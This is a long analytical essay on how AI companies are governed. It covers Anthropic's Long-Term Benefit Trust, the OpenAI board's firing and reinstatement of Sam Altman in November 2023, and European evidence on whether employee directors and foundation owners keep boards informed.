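The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information reasonably suited to the Trust's purpose. The company can withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidential data or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. Anthropic must also warn the Trust before certain major steps. Loops gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring a majority of the shares.

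In 2024 Anthropic also promised to promptly share the results of its tests for dangerous capabilities with both its board and the Trust. A designated officer would report to both every quarter on whether the company was following its safety policy. Anthropic has since rewritten that policy.

Some press accounts describe the Trust as more powerful than this. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says it can block important decisions. Loops reads the documents as giving the Trust a warning, after which it has to act through its directors. If trustees learned on Monday that a dangerous model was due out on Friday, they could call the directors they had elected and replace any who would not listen, but the board would still have to vote.

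#### Can shareholders override it?

When Anthropic announced the Trust, it described "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rises as the Trust gains power. Critics concluded that shareholders might strip the Trust of its powers as soon as it did anything they really disliked.

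Reports have put the required share of the vote at 85%, but that figure is hard to confirm. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor its lawyers' account gives a percentage. The certificate of incorporation, the company's founding document, does set a voting threshold for changing the Trust's provisions. But under the version that AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* examined in 2024, shareholders could make such changes only if at least 75% of the board also agreed. On a board of seven, that would mean six directors, including at least three of the four whom the Trust elects.

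Loops examined the certificate in force in October 2026 and found no clause that let shareholders override the Trust. Converting the Trust's Class T stock into ordinary shares required the Trust's consent. Loops inferred that the failsafe must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. So 85% of shareholders may have been able to abolish the Trust, but the certificate does not show this. The prospectus of 26 October then described new terms that let founders and employees together overrule the Trust.

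If abolishing the Trust takes 85% of the votes, holders of a little more than 15% could prevent it. That makes the Trust fairly hard to abolish and gives any large block of shareholders who support it considerable power over its future.

Fried and Reiter approve of the failsafe. They think trustees who know that investors can remove them will push the company somewhat towards safety without doing anything drastic, and will avoid the fate of Ben & Jerry's. That seems right for small disputes, because few investors will bother to organise against a delay that costs them 2%, though nearly all of them will if it costs half the company's value. But Anthropic wrote that it created the Trust for "extreme events", not everyday decisions. A threat to humanity might call for a very expensive delay, and the failsafe is most likely to defeat the Trust in that situation.

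### Denmark's industrial foundations

Fried counts only three companies that have ever had such guardians. Denmark has had something similar for more than a century. Many Danish companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk, belong wholly or partly to nonprofit foundations that control them through voting shares. Such foundations control about a quarter of the country's hundred largest companies, according to Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School.

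Danish employees also have a right to board seats. In a company with at least 35 employees, they can elect half as many directors as the shareholders do, or about a third of the board. Employees can also elect members of the foundation's own board. Danish companies controlled by foundations can therefore have both a controlling nonprofit and employee directors, as a reformed OpenAI might.

Fama and Jensen's reasoning suggests that companies controlled by nonprofits should do badly. Thomsen and Caspar Rose compared listed Danish companies in "Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance" (2004) and found that those owned by foundations did no worse than the others. Thomsen and three colleagues reported in "Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners" (2018) that foundation-owned companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. Replacing managers less often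 could mean that the owners were patient or that nobody was pushing poor managers out. The companies' longer survival is some reason to believe that the owners were patient.

These comparisons can't show that foundations cause good results, because founders tend to give a company to a foundation when it is already successful. Danish foundations also own large stakes in their companies and live on the dividends, so they lose money if the companies do badly, whereas Anthropic's Trust does not. A public authority also supervises them. The OpenAI Foundation is a closer match to them because it owns shares and attorneys general oversee it.

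In "The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms" (2021), Hansmann and Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies performed better when the foundation kept more distance from the company, for instance by having fewer people on both boards. They argued that foundation directors at a distance judge the company by its results, as an owner would, while directors who also run it end up defending their own decisions. Another possible explanation is that foundations have less reason to interfere in companies that are already well run. But if Hansmann and Thomsen are right, OpenAI's overlapping boards could make the Foundation worse at protecting both the public and the company's money.

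All these studies measure financial performance. A foundation whose company sells beer or insulin rarely has to choose between profits and a catastrophe for other people, so the studies give no direct evidence that a foundation would stop a dangerous release. They do weaken the claim that a company without profit-seeking owners must waste its money.

### Adding employees to an independent board

Employee directors could fix two weaknesses of an independent board. Trustees and outside directors depend on what managers choose to tell them, and an employee director may know what managers left out. Employees also have a reason, which trustees lack, to look into an accountant's suspicions, because they could lose their jobs and shares if the chief executive plunders the company.

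Novo Nordisk is an example of what staff seats can add. In October 2025, after the company had lost ground in weight-loss drugs, its controlling foundation wanted a faster change of directors than the board did. The chair and six other directors agreed to leave. The four employee directors stayed, because shareholders had not elected them and could not replace them. The foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, also became the company's chair. This reduced the distance between foundation and company that Hansmann and Thomsen favoured, but the board still had four directors who did not owe him their seats.

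Employees on the board could undermine its independence, since they gain from the company's growth. In 2023, most of OpenAI's staff sided with the chief executive against the nonprofit's directors. At Anthropic, the effect would depend on whose seats employees took.

| Change to Anthropic's board | Trust | Shareholders | Employees | Trust has a majority? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 0 | Yes |
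| Add two employee seats | 4 | 3 | 2 | No |
| Give employees two of the Trust's seats | 2 | 3 | 2 | No |
| Give employees two of the shareholders' seats | 4 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Add two employee seats and two Trust seats | 6 | 3 | 2 | Yes |

In the second row, two employee directors who hold a lot of stock could join the shareholders' three directors and approve a release by five votes to four, against the Trust's directors. They might instead side with the Trust and give it a larger majority than it has now. Either way, trustees would no longer control the result, and founders who dislike a cautious Trust might support employee seats for that reason. Taking the seats from shareholders instead protects the Trust, but leaves investors with one director to defend them against waste and self-dealing.

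The OpenAI Foundation appoints all of the company's directors, so it could let the staff nominate one and still choose the rest. But it could also remove that director, who might therefore hesitate to criticise the Foundation. A staff member on the Safety and Security Committee would have more influence over releases, since the committee can stop one by itself. However, this would add someone whose pay depends on the company's growth to a small group that the conditions keep separate from the company.

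Safety staff could also have a right to take their concerns directly to Anthropic's trustees or OpenAI's committee without a manager's permission. They wouldn't get a vote, and nobody would lose a seat. The trustees already have a broad right to ask for test results, and staff could tell them which results to ask for.

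## OpenAI in November 2023: the board, the insiders and the staff

OpenAI's nonprofit board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023 because it no longer trusted what he told it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Within five days Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had fired him were off the board.

### Who sat on the board

The board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who studied AI policy at Georgetown University. Although employees held half the seats, none of them was an employee director, because the board chose its own members and the staff had no say.

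Investors had no say either. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the for-profit company that the nonprofit controlled, but had no board seat or vote. The three outside directors held no stake in the company. This arrangement was close to what supporters of an independent nonprofit board want.

Altman and Brockman took no part in the vote. The three outside directors made up only half the board, so they needed the vote of Sutskever, an employee, to fire Altman.

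### Five days

On the Friday, OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was leaving his job and the board, and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, would run the company temporarily. The directors wrote that he had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned as president. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023), reports followed the same day that three more people had left, including the director of research.

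Over the weekend the remaining directors talked to Anthropic's leaders about a merger that would have put Anthropic in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever, who opposed the idea, recalled that Anthropic raised practical obstacles and that the talks ended almost at once. Meanwhile, OpenAI's executives pressed the directors to resign. Murati led the effort to bring Altman back as interim chief executive, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new research group at Microsoft.

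On Monday employees, including Sutskever, began signing a letter telling the directors that they were "incapable of overseeing OpenAI". The signatories threatened to join a new group at Microsoft, which they said had promised jobs for all of them, unless every director resigned after appointing new independent directors and reinstating Altman and Brockman, according to the text in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*. By the end of the day 747 of the 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

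The two sides settled late on Tuesday 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman as president, but neither got his board seat back at first. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair. The staff had suggested him in their letter. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat.

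In March 2024 Altman rejoined the board with three new directors, who had run large organisations but were not known for work on AI safety. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI during the crisis, later testified that she worried the directors who replaced Toner and McCauley lacked "the same kind of safety experience", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

### What the directors were told

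Most of what outsiders know about the board's reasons comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, a co-founder who left the board in 2018, accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning OpenAI's charitable purpose. The case went to trial in the spring of 2026.

According to the Daily Journal, Toner said in a video deposition shown to the jury that the board had learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from social media and that she was used to not being told things. She had also said, in a May 2024 podcast interview, that Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's venture fund and had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. OpenAI has said that the fund was in Altman's name temporarily and that he had no financial interest in it.

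The complaint about ChatGPT is the best known but probably not the most serious. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research preview, using technology much like what it already sold to developers, and few people there expected it to become famous. The complaint about safety processes seems more serious, because directors who have the wrong information about those processes cannot tell whether they work.

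Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were all directors and almost certainly knew that ChatGPT was about to launch, but if Toner is right, none of them told the outside directors beforehand. Putting employees on a board doesn't guarantee that the board hears what they know. Each may assume that another has passed it on, or may not think it matters.

In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, but had not planned it, because it did not seem feasible until most of the directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam". Three directors left during 2023, cutting the board from nine members to six. Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever came to her with some of his concerns, according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*.

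Sutskever, an insider with a board seat, a vote and a director's right to see the company's records, kept his worst suspicions from most of his fellow directors until he thought they would act on them. Freeman and Lazear expected employees to be honest with managers only if they had some power over what happened next, and one vote apparently did not give Sutskever enough. An employee director facing eight colleagues who liked the chief executive might well stay quiet for the same reason.

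#### How the evidence travelled

After Sutskever talked to the three outside directors, one or all of them asked him for screenshots. He wrote a 52-page memo, and on its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He sent it only to those three directors, in a disappearing email, because he was afraid it might leak. He thought that if Altman found out about the discussions, Altman would "find a way to make them disappear". He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

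Most, and perhaps all, of the screenshots came from Murati, who was not a director. She later testified that Altman had "undermined" her and had not always told the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Some of what the directors read had therefore passed from an executive to Murati, then to Sutskever, then to them.

The memo's section on GPT-4 Turbo, a model that OpenAI announced in November 2023, shows why this is a problem. Musk's lawyer claimed at the trial that Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely told colleagues that it didn't need one. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid as an expert witness, testified that if the claim were true, no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. Sutskever admitted in his deposition that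 he did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He had relied on Murati and had not asked the executive whose opinion Altman had allegedly misrepresented. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

Anyone who worked on the reviews could probably have told the directors in a few minutes whether one had taken place. In the memo, Sutskever suggested several colleagues the directors could talk to, but he did not know whether anyone had talked to them. A right for safety staff to contact the outside directors directly would have helped.

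#### Altman's account and the lawyers' review

Altman disputes this description of him. According to Wang (2026), in *Musk v. Altman live updates*, he testified that there had been "misunderstandings", said "I was not trying to deceive the board", and called his removal an "incredible betrayal". KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the advisory jury sided with OpenAI and that the judge adopted its verdict. The trial was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Altman misled the directors.

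The new board had already asked the law firm WilmerHale to examine the firing. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, according to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024. They attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors. They concluded that the board had acted within its powers and had accurately described its reasons in public, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They also criticised the directors for acting hastily, without warning the main people affected, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

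The lawyers also concluded that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. People sometimes cite this against Toner, but her main complaint was about honesty. She claimed that the board could not rely on Altman to tell it how well the safety processes worked, not that it fired him over a dangerous product.

The lawyers who conducted the review reported to Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back. Sutskever, who had little reason to flatter them, said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. But OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders can't see which accusations the lawyers checked or what they concluded about each one. The lawyers reported that trust had broken down but did not publicly say who was to blame.

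### Why the firing did not hold

The episode contains little evidence of managers taking money. Shivon Zilis, a director from 2020 to 2023, testified that she was uneasy about a proposed deal to buy electricity from Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had financial interests. Helion had not yet shown that its technology worked at scale. But according to Wang, the two men had disclosed their interests and did not vote on the deal. Boards normally ask this of directors in that position. The accountant who suspects secret contracts would need a board that could also remove the chief executive and keep him out. OpenAI's board removed Altman but did not manage to keep him out.

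No one had the legal power to overrule the directors, but OpenAI depended on people who could leave and on computing power that Microsoft supplied. Microsoft also had a licence to much of OpenAI's technology, so employees who moved there could have continued similar work. Nadella testified that he had only asked the board for clarity and prepared to hire Altman and the staff if necessary. He denied demanding Altman's return, but Musk's lawyer argued that Microsoft had been instrumental in bringing him back.

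Whatever Nadella intended, his offer made the staff's threat to resign believable, because everyone at OpenAI could leave together for the same new employer, whereas an engineer who resigns alone may achieve nothing.

#### The share sale

When the board fired Altman, OpenAI was arranging for investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital to buy stakes in the company from its employees. These stakes were rights to part of the company's profits and carried no votes. The price valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. The firing put the sale in doubt, and it went ahead only after Altman had returned.

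The planned employee share sale gave staff a powerful reason to want Sam Altman back. They could have signed the letter to protect the sale, even though leaving for Microsoft would probably have ended it. They wrote only that they "may choose to resign", so they could sign without intending to leave, and the threat would protect the sale if the board gave way. Microsoft promised to match employees' pay, but it is unclear whether this would have covered a gain of $1 million from the sale.

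The evidence that money decided the matter is circumstantial. Sutskever testified that he had not been worried about losing his stake, which was worth about $5 billion two years later, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). But he had voted for the firing, so he isn't a typical signatory.

#### Loyalty

The best evidence of loyalty to Altman is that Brockman and, reportedly, three others left on the Friday, before Microsoft had made its offer. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees and saying "There's been an evil coup". If those reports were accurate, the staff heard one side's version directly from two well-liked founders.

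Loyalty alone is unlikely to lead 97% of any workforce to sign such a letter. Murati had supplied evidence against Altman and then campaigned for his return, and Sutskever also changed sides. In her 2024 interview, Toner said employees were afraid to oppose Altman because they had seen him retaliate against critics, an interpretation he would no doubt dispute. Once several hundred people had signed, colleagues could easily notice whose names were missing, so the last hundred signatures are weaker evidence of what the signers thought than the first hundred.

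#### Fear of collapse, and a silent board

Sutskever testified that he changed his mind and signed the staff letter to keep the company from being destroyed. OpenAI's executives had warned the directors that the company would not survive without Altman, and that its collapse would be contrary to its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. The staff quoted a similar remark in their letter.

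Toner's answer makes sense for a nonprofit director. OpenAI's purpose was to ensure that advanced AI benefits humanity, and the company's survival could conceivably work against that. Sutskever also thought this was possible, but he was sure it was not the case that weekend. But employees learned from the remark that the people in charge of their employer might be willing to let it fail, in which case they would lose their jobs and their shares.

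The directors could have tried to persuade the staff, but they never explained what Altman had been less than candid about. Shear, whom they had just hired, threatened to resign unless they showed him evidence of wrongdoing. The directors may have had reasonable grounds for their silence, since the evidence came largely from Murati, who was running the company at the time, and an accusation might have led to a lawsuit. They also seem not to have expected resistance. Sutskever testified that he had not expected the staff to "feel strongly either way", and he blamed the rush on the board's inexperience.

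Fear of collapse and the board's silence are the best supported of these explanations, because people on both sides describe them. The two also reinforced each other. Employees who knew only that the board had said Altman was not "consistently candid" had to decide whether to risk the company on that basis. If they had known about the 52 pages of accusations, some might have thought some disruption worthwhile.

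### With a different board

Nobody can rerun those five days, so any answer about how another arrangement would have worked is inference.

A board observer from the staff might have helped with routine matters. At an ordinary meeting in the autumn of 2022, an observer who knew about ChatGPT could have mentioned it, though three directors who knew about it apparently didn't. The observer would probably have made no difference to Altman's firing, because Sutskever and the outside directors discussed it privately, out of Altman's hearing. An observer from Microsoft would have been left out too. Microsoft got a non-voting observer on the board after the crisis and gave up the position in July 2024.

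A shareholder vote would probably have kept Altman in office. Microsoft and the investors in the share sale had strong financial reasons to want the firing reversed, and if they had elected the directors, the board might never have dared to fire him. On Williamson's view, keeping him would have been the right result for investors, and by the time of the trial OpenAI was valued at $852 billion, about ten times its valuation in the 2023 share sale. But shareholders would have been protecting a manager whom the directors distrusted, and they knew even less than the directors about whether that distrust was justified.

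The episode also complicates Williamson's claim that investors without votes are defenceless. Microsoft had no formal power but got an outcome it could accept. It was supplying much of its investment over time, partly as computing power, and OpenAI needed the rest. Investors who provide all their money upfront don't have this leverage.

**An elected employee director** would have changed both what the board knew and how it voted. The most likely benefit is a warning, because somebody who had campaigned for the staff's votes should have known better than Sutskever how they would react. That director might have persuaded the others to gather first-hand evidence and prepare an explanation before acting. If the director had seen the memo and supported the firing, some employees might have believed a colleague more readily than three outsiders they seldom saw. But the duty of confidentiality would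 have stopped the director from showing them the evidence unless the board agreed.

It is at least as likely that an elected director would have opposed the firing. If that person had held Sutskever's seat and voted with Altman and Brockman, the vote would have tied three to three, and Altman would have stayed. If the elected director had instead held an added seventh seat, the board could still have fired him by four votes to three, but the staff's own representative would have dissented. A director who had supported the firing would soon have needed the votes of a workforce in which 747 of 770 people had asked for Altman back.

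## Whether employee directors inform a board: evidence from Germany, Norway and Finland

We can't tell from OpenAI's crisis whether employee directors would have kept the outside directors better informed, because staff had elected none of the insiders on its board. Several European countries have had elected employee directors for decades, and economists have compared companies that have them with similar ones that don't. Nearly all of these studies measure pay, investment and jobs. Directors' knowledge is much harder to measure, so it helps to start with theories of why boards learn some things and not others.

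### What a chief executive tells the board

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) starts from the fact that directors advise the chief executive and can also overrule him. They do both better when they know more, and much of what they know comes from him. If he shares what he knows, he gets better advice, but he also makes it easier for them to impose a project he doesn't want.

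Suppose good advice on a project is worth 10 to the chief executive, and keeping control of the project is worth 40. A strict board would overrule him 50% of the time if he told it what he knows, and 10% of the time if he didn't. Telling it raises his chance of losing control by 40 percentage points, an expected loss of 16, which is more than the advice is worth, so he says nothing. A board half as strict would overrule him 25% of the time if informed and 5% if not. His expected loss from telling that board is only 8, so he tells it. In the full model he also benefits a little if the board that overrules him is well informed, which makes him slightly more open than these numbers suggest.

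Shareholders may therefore do better with a board that is fairly friendly to the chief executive. Adams and Ferreira wrote a few years after the Enron scandal, when American lawmakers wanted more independent directors, and warned that independence would not improve governance unless directors also got better access to information.

A director elected by the staff might provide that access. The model has no such director, but it implies that adding one would have two opposite effects. The board would learn some things that only the chief executive knew before, but it might also become stricter, and then the chief executive would tell it less.

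Suppose a board learns 80% of the important facts when the chief executive is open with it and 20% when he isn't, and an employee director would know 30% of them either way. If the chief executive stays open after the employee joins, the board learns 86%. If he stops being open, it learns 44%, down from 80% before the employee joined.

This loss matters less in the engineer's case. A manager who wants to release a model gains little from the board's advice about a test result that could stop the release, so he might hide the result even from a friendly board. An employee director can reveal it without depriving the board of information it would otherwise have heard. The board would lose other information, such as the chief executive's doubts about a new product or a deal he is still considering, which he would share only with people he trusts.

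Employee directors don't necessarily make a board stricter. Adams and Ferreira assume that insiders whose careers depend on the chief executive stand to lose by opposing him. They also cite evidence that managers often want the same things as workers. If so, the chief executive might speak more freely to a board with employees on it, but that board would also check him less.

The effect also depends on how a country organises its boards. Large German companies have a management board, which runs the company, and a separate supervisory board, which monitors the managers. In the model, a chief executive can get advice from the management board, so he tells the supervisory board nothing if he values control highly enough. Adams and Ferreira quote an earlier account of German companies, according to which the flow of information to supervisors is often "sparse". A chief executive who already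 tells the supervisory board very little won't tell it much less when employees join. At a Delaware company, one board does both jobs and the chief executive has more to hold back, so the German experience probably understates this risk.

An American company could reduce the risk by putting the employee on a committee that only monitors management. Adams and Ferreira compare the audit committee, which examines the accounts, to a supervisory board, and a safety committee could work similarly. The chief executive would still seek advice from the rest of the board, but would worry about what those directors passed on.

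### Why an insider would speak up

An employee director may know something and still not tell the board. *Determinants of Board Size and Composition* (Raheja 2005) models a board whose inside directors know more than the outsiders about the quality of the company's projects. The outsiders can get the insiders to share what they know because the board chooses the next chief executive. A head of research who knows that the chief executive's favourite project is failing might tell the outside directors in the hope of getting his job.

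An engineer elected by the staff is very unlikely to become chief executive, so the outside directors can't offer that job as a reward. By Raheja's reasoning, senior executives should make better informants than ordinary employees. But an executive competing for the job also has a reason to exaggerate, and the outside directors may not know enough to notice.

Employee directors need staff votes to keep their seats. Staff who want warning of layoffs will re-elect a director who reveals such plans, but they may be less willing to re-elect one who tells the board that their own model has a dangerous flaw and needs six more months of work. Elections may therefore produce directors who talk freely about some subjects and avoid others, including the ones that matter most to people outside the company.

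### German law on employee directors

German employees get seats only on the supervisory board, which appoints the managers and can dismiss them. They have a third of the seats in companies with more than 500 employees in Germany, and half in companies with more than 2,000. Older rules give employees half the seats in coal and steel companies with more than 1,000 employees, and add a neutral member to prevent ties.

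An AI developer with 3,000 employees, all in Germany, would have a supervisory board of twelve members. Shareholders would choose six, and the other six would be four employees, including at least one senior manager, and two trade union representatives.

If the six shareholder directors supported a plan and the six employee directors opposed it, the vote would tie. If a second vote also tied, the chair could cast an extra vote and the plan would pass seven to six. Electing the chair takes two thirds of the board, but if nobody gets that many votes, the shareholder directors choose alone. The employee directors therefore can't win a vote against united shareholder directors.

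The supervisory board might not vote on a dangerous release. The managers run the company, and the board can block a decision in advance only if it or the company's statutes have listed that kind of decision as needing the board's consent. If the board refuses consent, the managers can ask the shareholders, who can override the refusal with three quarters of the votes cast.

### Keeping matters away from employee directors

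Shareholder directors can move a sensitive subject to a committee, and German law doesn't require most committees to have the same mix of members as the full board. But in 1993 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that a board could not keep employee directors off its personnel committee merely because employees had elected them. A company now needs a better reason to exclude them, though a majority determined to do so can often find one.

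Preparatory meetings are harder to police. According to INSEAD Knowledge, shareholder and employee directors on German supervisory boards often settle their positions in separate meetings beforehand, leaving little real discussion for the formal meeting. If managers attend only the shareholders' preparatory meeting, the shareholder directors may hear about doubts and alternatives, while the employee directors see only the finished proposal.

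Employee directors can use their own meeting to compare what they know. Talks before a decision can also win concessions. In one case that INSEAD Knowledge describes, employees obtained a pledge of no domestic plant closures or forced layoffs until at least 2025. But a concession doesn't show that the shareholder directors learned anything new.

Any member of a German supervisory board can require the managers to report to the whole board on the company's affairs. As in Delaware, this right helps only a director who already knows what to ask about.

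Finnish law gives companies a simpler way to keep employees off the board. If a company with at least 150 staff and its employees can't agree on an arrangement, the employees can claim a fifth of the seats, but the company decides whether those seats are on the board or in the management group. In either body, employee representatives take no part in decisions on choosing, dismissing or paying managers, or on staff wages.

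### German companies before and after 1994

Until 1994, even a small German stock corporation generally had to give employees a third of its supervisory board. A reform removed the requirement for companies with fewer than 500 employees that incorporated after August of that year, but older companies remained bound by it. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) compares companies that incorporated shortly before and shortly after the reform. When a company incorporated could matter for other reasons, such as the state of the economy, so the paper also checks its results against limited liability companies of the same ages, which the reform didn't affect.

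They were testing a prediction, associated with Jensen and Meckling, that employee directors would raise wages and reduce investment. Suppose a company is considering a machine that costs 100 and would bring in 115. If employee directors could use their seats to claim 20 of that in higher wages, the owners would get back only 95 and wouldn't buy the machine.

In the study, companies with and without employee directors paid about the same wages, and employees received about the same share of what the company produced. Jäger and colleagues found no effect on pay even in companies with especially flexible wages. Investment was, if anything, higher, and according to NBER's *Worker Representation on Company Boards Raises Investment* (2020), the companies with employee directors had 40 to 50% more long-term capital.

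That is a large difference for a third of the seats on a board that doesn't run the company, so it deserves some caution. In the 2019 version of the paper, the economists wrote that employee representation raises investment, but in the 2021 version they wrote only that it does so "if anything". The evidence that employee directors do not reduce investment is much stronger than the evidence that they increase it.

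The 2019 version suggested two explanations for the extra investment. Employees might use their seats to bargain for it, because new machines keep jobs in place, or regular contact on the board might improve communication between the two sides. Only the second explanation involves information, and data on capital and wages can't distinguish between them. Jäger and colleagues found no clear effect on profits or the companies' borrowing costs, which doesn't show whether the extra investment wasted money or came from better decisions.

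In a research brief for the Cato Institute, they added that effects on wages were no larger in industries with unusually high profits, where employees would gain most from more bargaining power. This is relevant to the fear that employees at a rich AI developer would use board seats to raise their pay. Freeman and Lazear thought industry-wide pay agreements might prevent such raises in Europe, but board seats also had no effect on pay at companies with flexible wages, which suggests that something else prevents them too.

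### Finnish representatives, mostly without votes

Finland's law took effect in 1991 and had a threshold of 150 employees, which *Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2024) used to estimate the law's effects. The paper compared companies that had 150 to 250 employees in 1988 with companies that had 50 to 149, and followed both groups until 1997. The two groups had followed parallel trends before the law, so the law was a plausible cause of any later divergence.

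The law mostly gave employees information and very little power. In a 1992 survey of 300 companies, 70% of those with employee representatives had put them on the management team, where fewer than 2% of them could vote. Only 22% had put them on the board of directors, where about three quarters could vote. About 81% of companies with 150 to 199 employees had adopted the law's arrangements or planned to, although some had similar arrangements before the law.

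| Effect of the Finnish law, 1991–97 | Estimate | Range consistent with the data (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Value produced per worker | about 7% higher | 1% to 13% higher |
| Average wages | about 2% higher | 0% to 5% higher |
| Capital per worker | about 4% higher | 6% lower to 13% higher |
| Companies surviving | 3.7 points higher | 0.4 points lower to 7.8 points higher |
| Workers leaving each year for no job | 2.2 points lower | 0.8 to 3.6 points lower |
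| Workers leaving each year for another job | 0.7 points lower | 2.7 points lower to 1.3 points higher |
| Profit margin | 0.1 points lower | 1.7 points lower to 1.5 points higher |

Some companies crossed the threshold after 1988, which made the two groups more alike, so the true effects on companies the law covered may be about twice these figures.

The most reliable result is the drop in people leaving without another job. Harju and colleagues tested many outcomes, so some were likely to look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop remained highly significant, but they did not list the productivity gain among the results that held up. The productivity gain also shrank and lost significance when they left out their adjustment for lasting differences between companies. The law probably didn't make companies less productive, and it may well have made them more so.

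Finland was in a deep recession in the early 1990s, and unemployment rose from 3.5% to about 16.5%. The fall in job losses fits Freeman and Lazear's argument that employees who can check bad news will agree to sacrifices that save the company. But wages rose slightly compared with the smaller companies, which suggests that representatives did not persuade their colleagues to accept lower pay. Employees may have made other concessions, such as changing jobs within the company, or managers may have found it harder to dismiss people after discussing the plan with them.

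The study contains some direct evidence about information. In 2020, Harju and colleagues surveyed 111 employee representatives and interviewed five from major companies. Fewer than 5% thought they could influence strategic decisions, while a quarter to two fifths thought they could influence matters such as cooperation and working conditions. One said of the body they sat on, "we can't make any decisions, everything comes already decided". Another said that members of the management group sought them out because the managers felt cut off from the employees.

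These people had volunteered for the role, and four out of five of those contacted did not respond to the survey. But managers were also positive in the 1992 survey, where 78% said the arrangements had improved cooperation. Among ordinary employees, the law had no detectable effect on views of relations with management in a national survey that included a question about how early they heard about changes to their work.

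Representatives and managers reported talking to each other more, but nobody measured whether company directors learned more, and most of the representatives weren't on the board. If the engineer's company had followed the Finnish pattern, a representative would have taken the missing test result to the management team, which might include the manager who had buried it. The chief executive might still want to know, but the outside directors probably wouldn't hear about it.

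Harju and colleagues also studied a 2008 law that extended workplace representation to companies with 20 to 29 employees. This is a weaker arrangement that gives employees no place on a company-wide body. Productivity, wages and company survival hardly changed, but employees reported better relations with management.

### Norway, and the question of cause

Norwegian employees can demand a director once their company has more than 30 staff, and up to a third of the board once it has more than 50. *Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?* (Blandhol, Mogstad and colleagues, 2020) followed people who changed jobs, using records that, according to VoxEU, cover all workers, companies and boards in Norway from 2004. Those who moved to a company with employee directors earned more there and faced less risk that their pay would drop when the company did badly.

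Companies with employee directors pay more, but they are also much larger and more unionised than other companies. According to the economists' brief for the Cato Institute, large, unionised companies pay more whether or not employees sit on the board. When Blandhol and colleagues compared companies of similar size and union membership, the advantage largely disappeared. They also compared companies on either side of the legal size thresholds, which gave an estimated wage effect of about −1%, according to Harju and colleagues. Blandhol and colleagues concluded that workers would not benefit from a law requiring employee directors.

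The same problem affects older German research. In *Does good corporate governance include employee representation?*, Fauver and Fuerst (2006) compared several hundred German companies and argued that employee directors bring "first-hand operational knowledge" to the board and make managers easier to monitor. They found that moderate representation could raise a company's value, particularly in industries where many parts of a company must work closely together. For example, employees who saw a delay on the factory floor would know before the accountants that next quarter's deliveries would be late.

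Of these studies, this one bears most directly on the claim that employee directors inform a board, and training and releasing an AI model requires a lot of coordination. But it mostly compared companies at one point in time, and employees' share of seats depended partly on company size. The higher value might therefore have come from something else that large, complex companies have in common. The study also inferred the flow of information from share prices rather than observing it.

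Addison and Schnabel (2009) surveyed the German evidence in *Worker Directors* and thought the best level of employee representation was probably below half. Gorton and Schmid (2002), for instance, found in *Class Struggle Inside the Firm* that companies where employees held half the board seats were worth considerably less than those where they held a third. Paster (2012) found the studies inconclusive, with positive and negative results that were often only weakly significant. Newer research uses better comparisons and finds smaller effects, which suggests that some of the earlier, larger effects reflected differences between the companies.

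### Why the effects are small

Jäger, Noy and Schoefer (2022), in *What Does Codetermination Do?*, reviewed this research and found that employee representation had either no effect or small positive effects, though the evidence did not rule out moderate gains in productivity, wages and job security. They also examined national reforms from the 1960s to the 2010s and found no effect on the wider economy or on relations between employers and staff.

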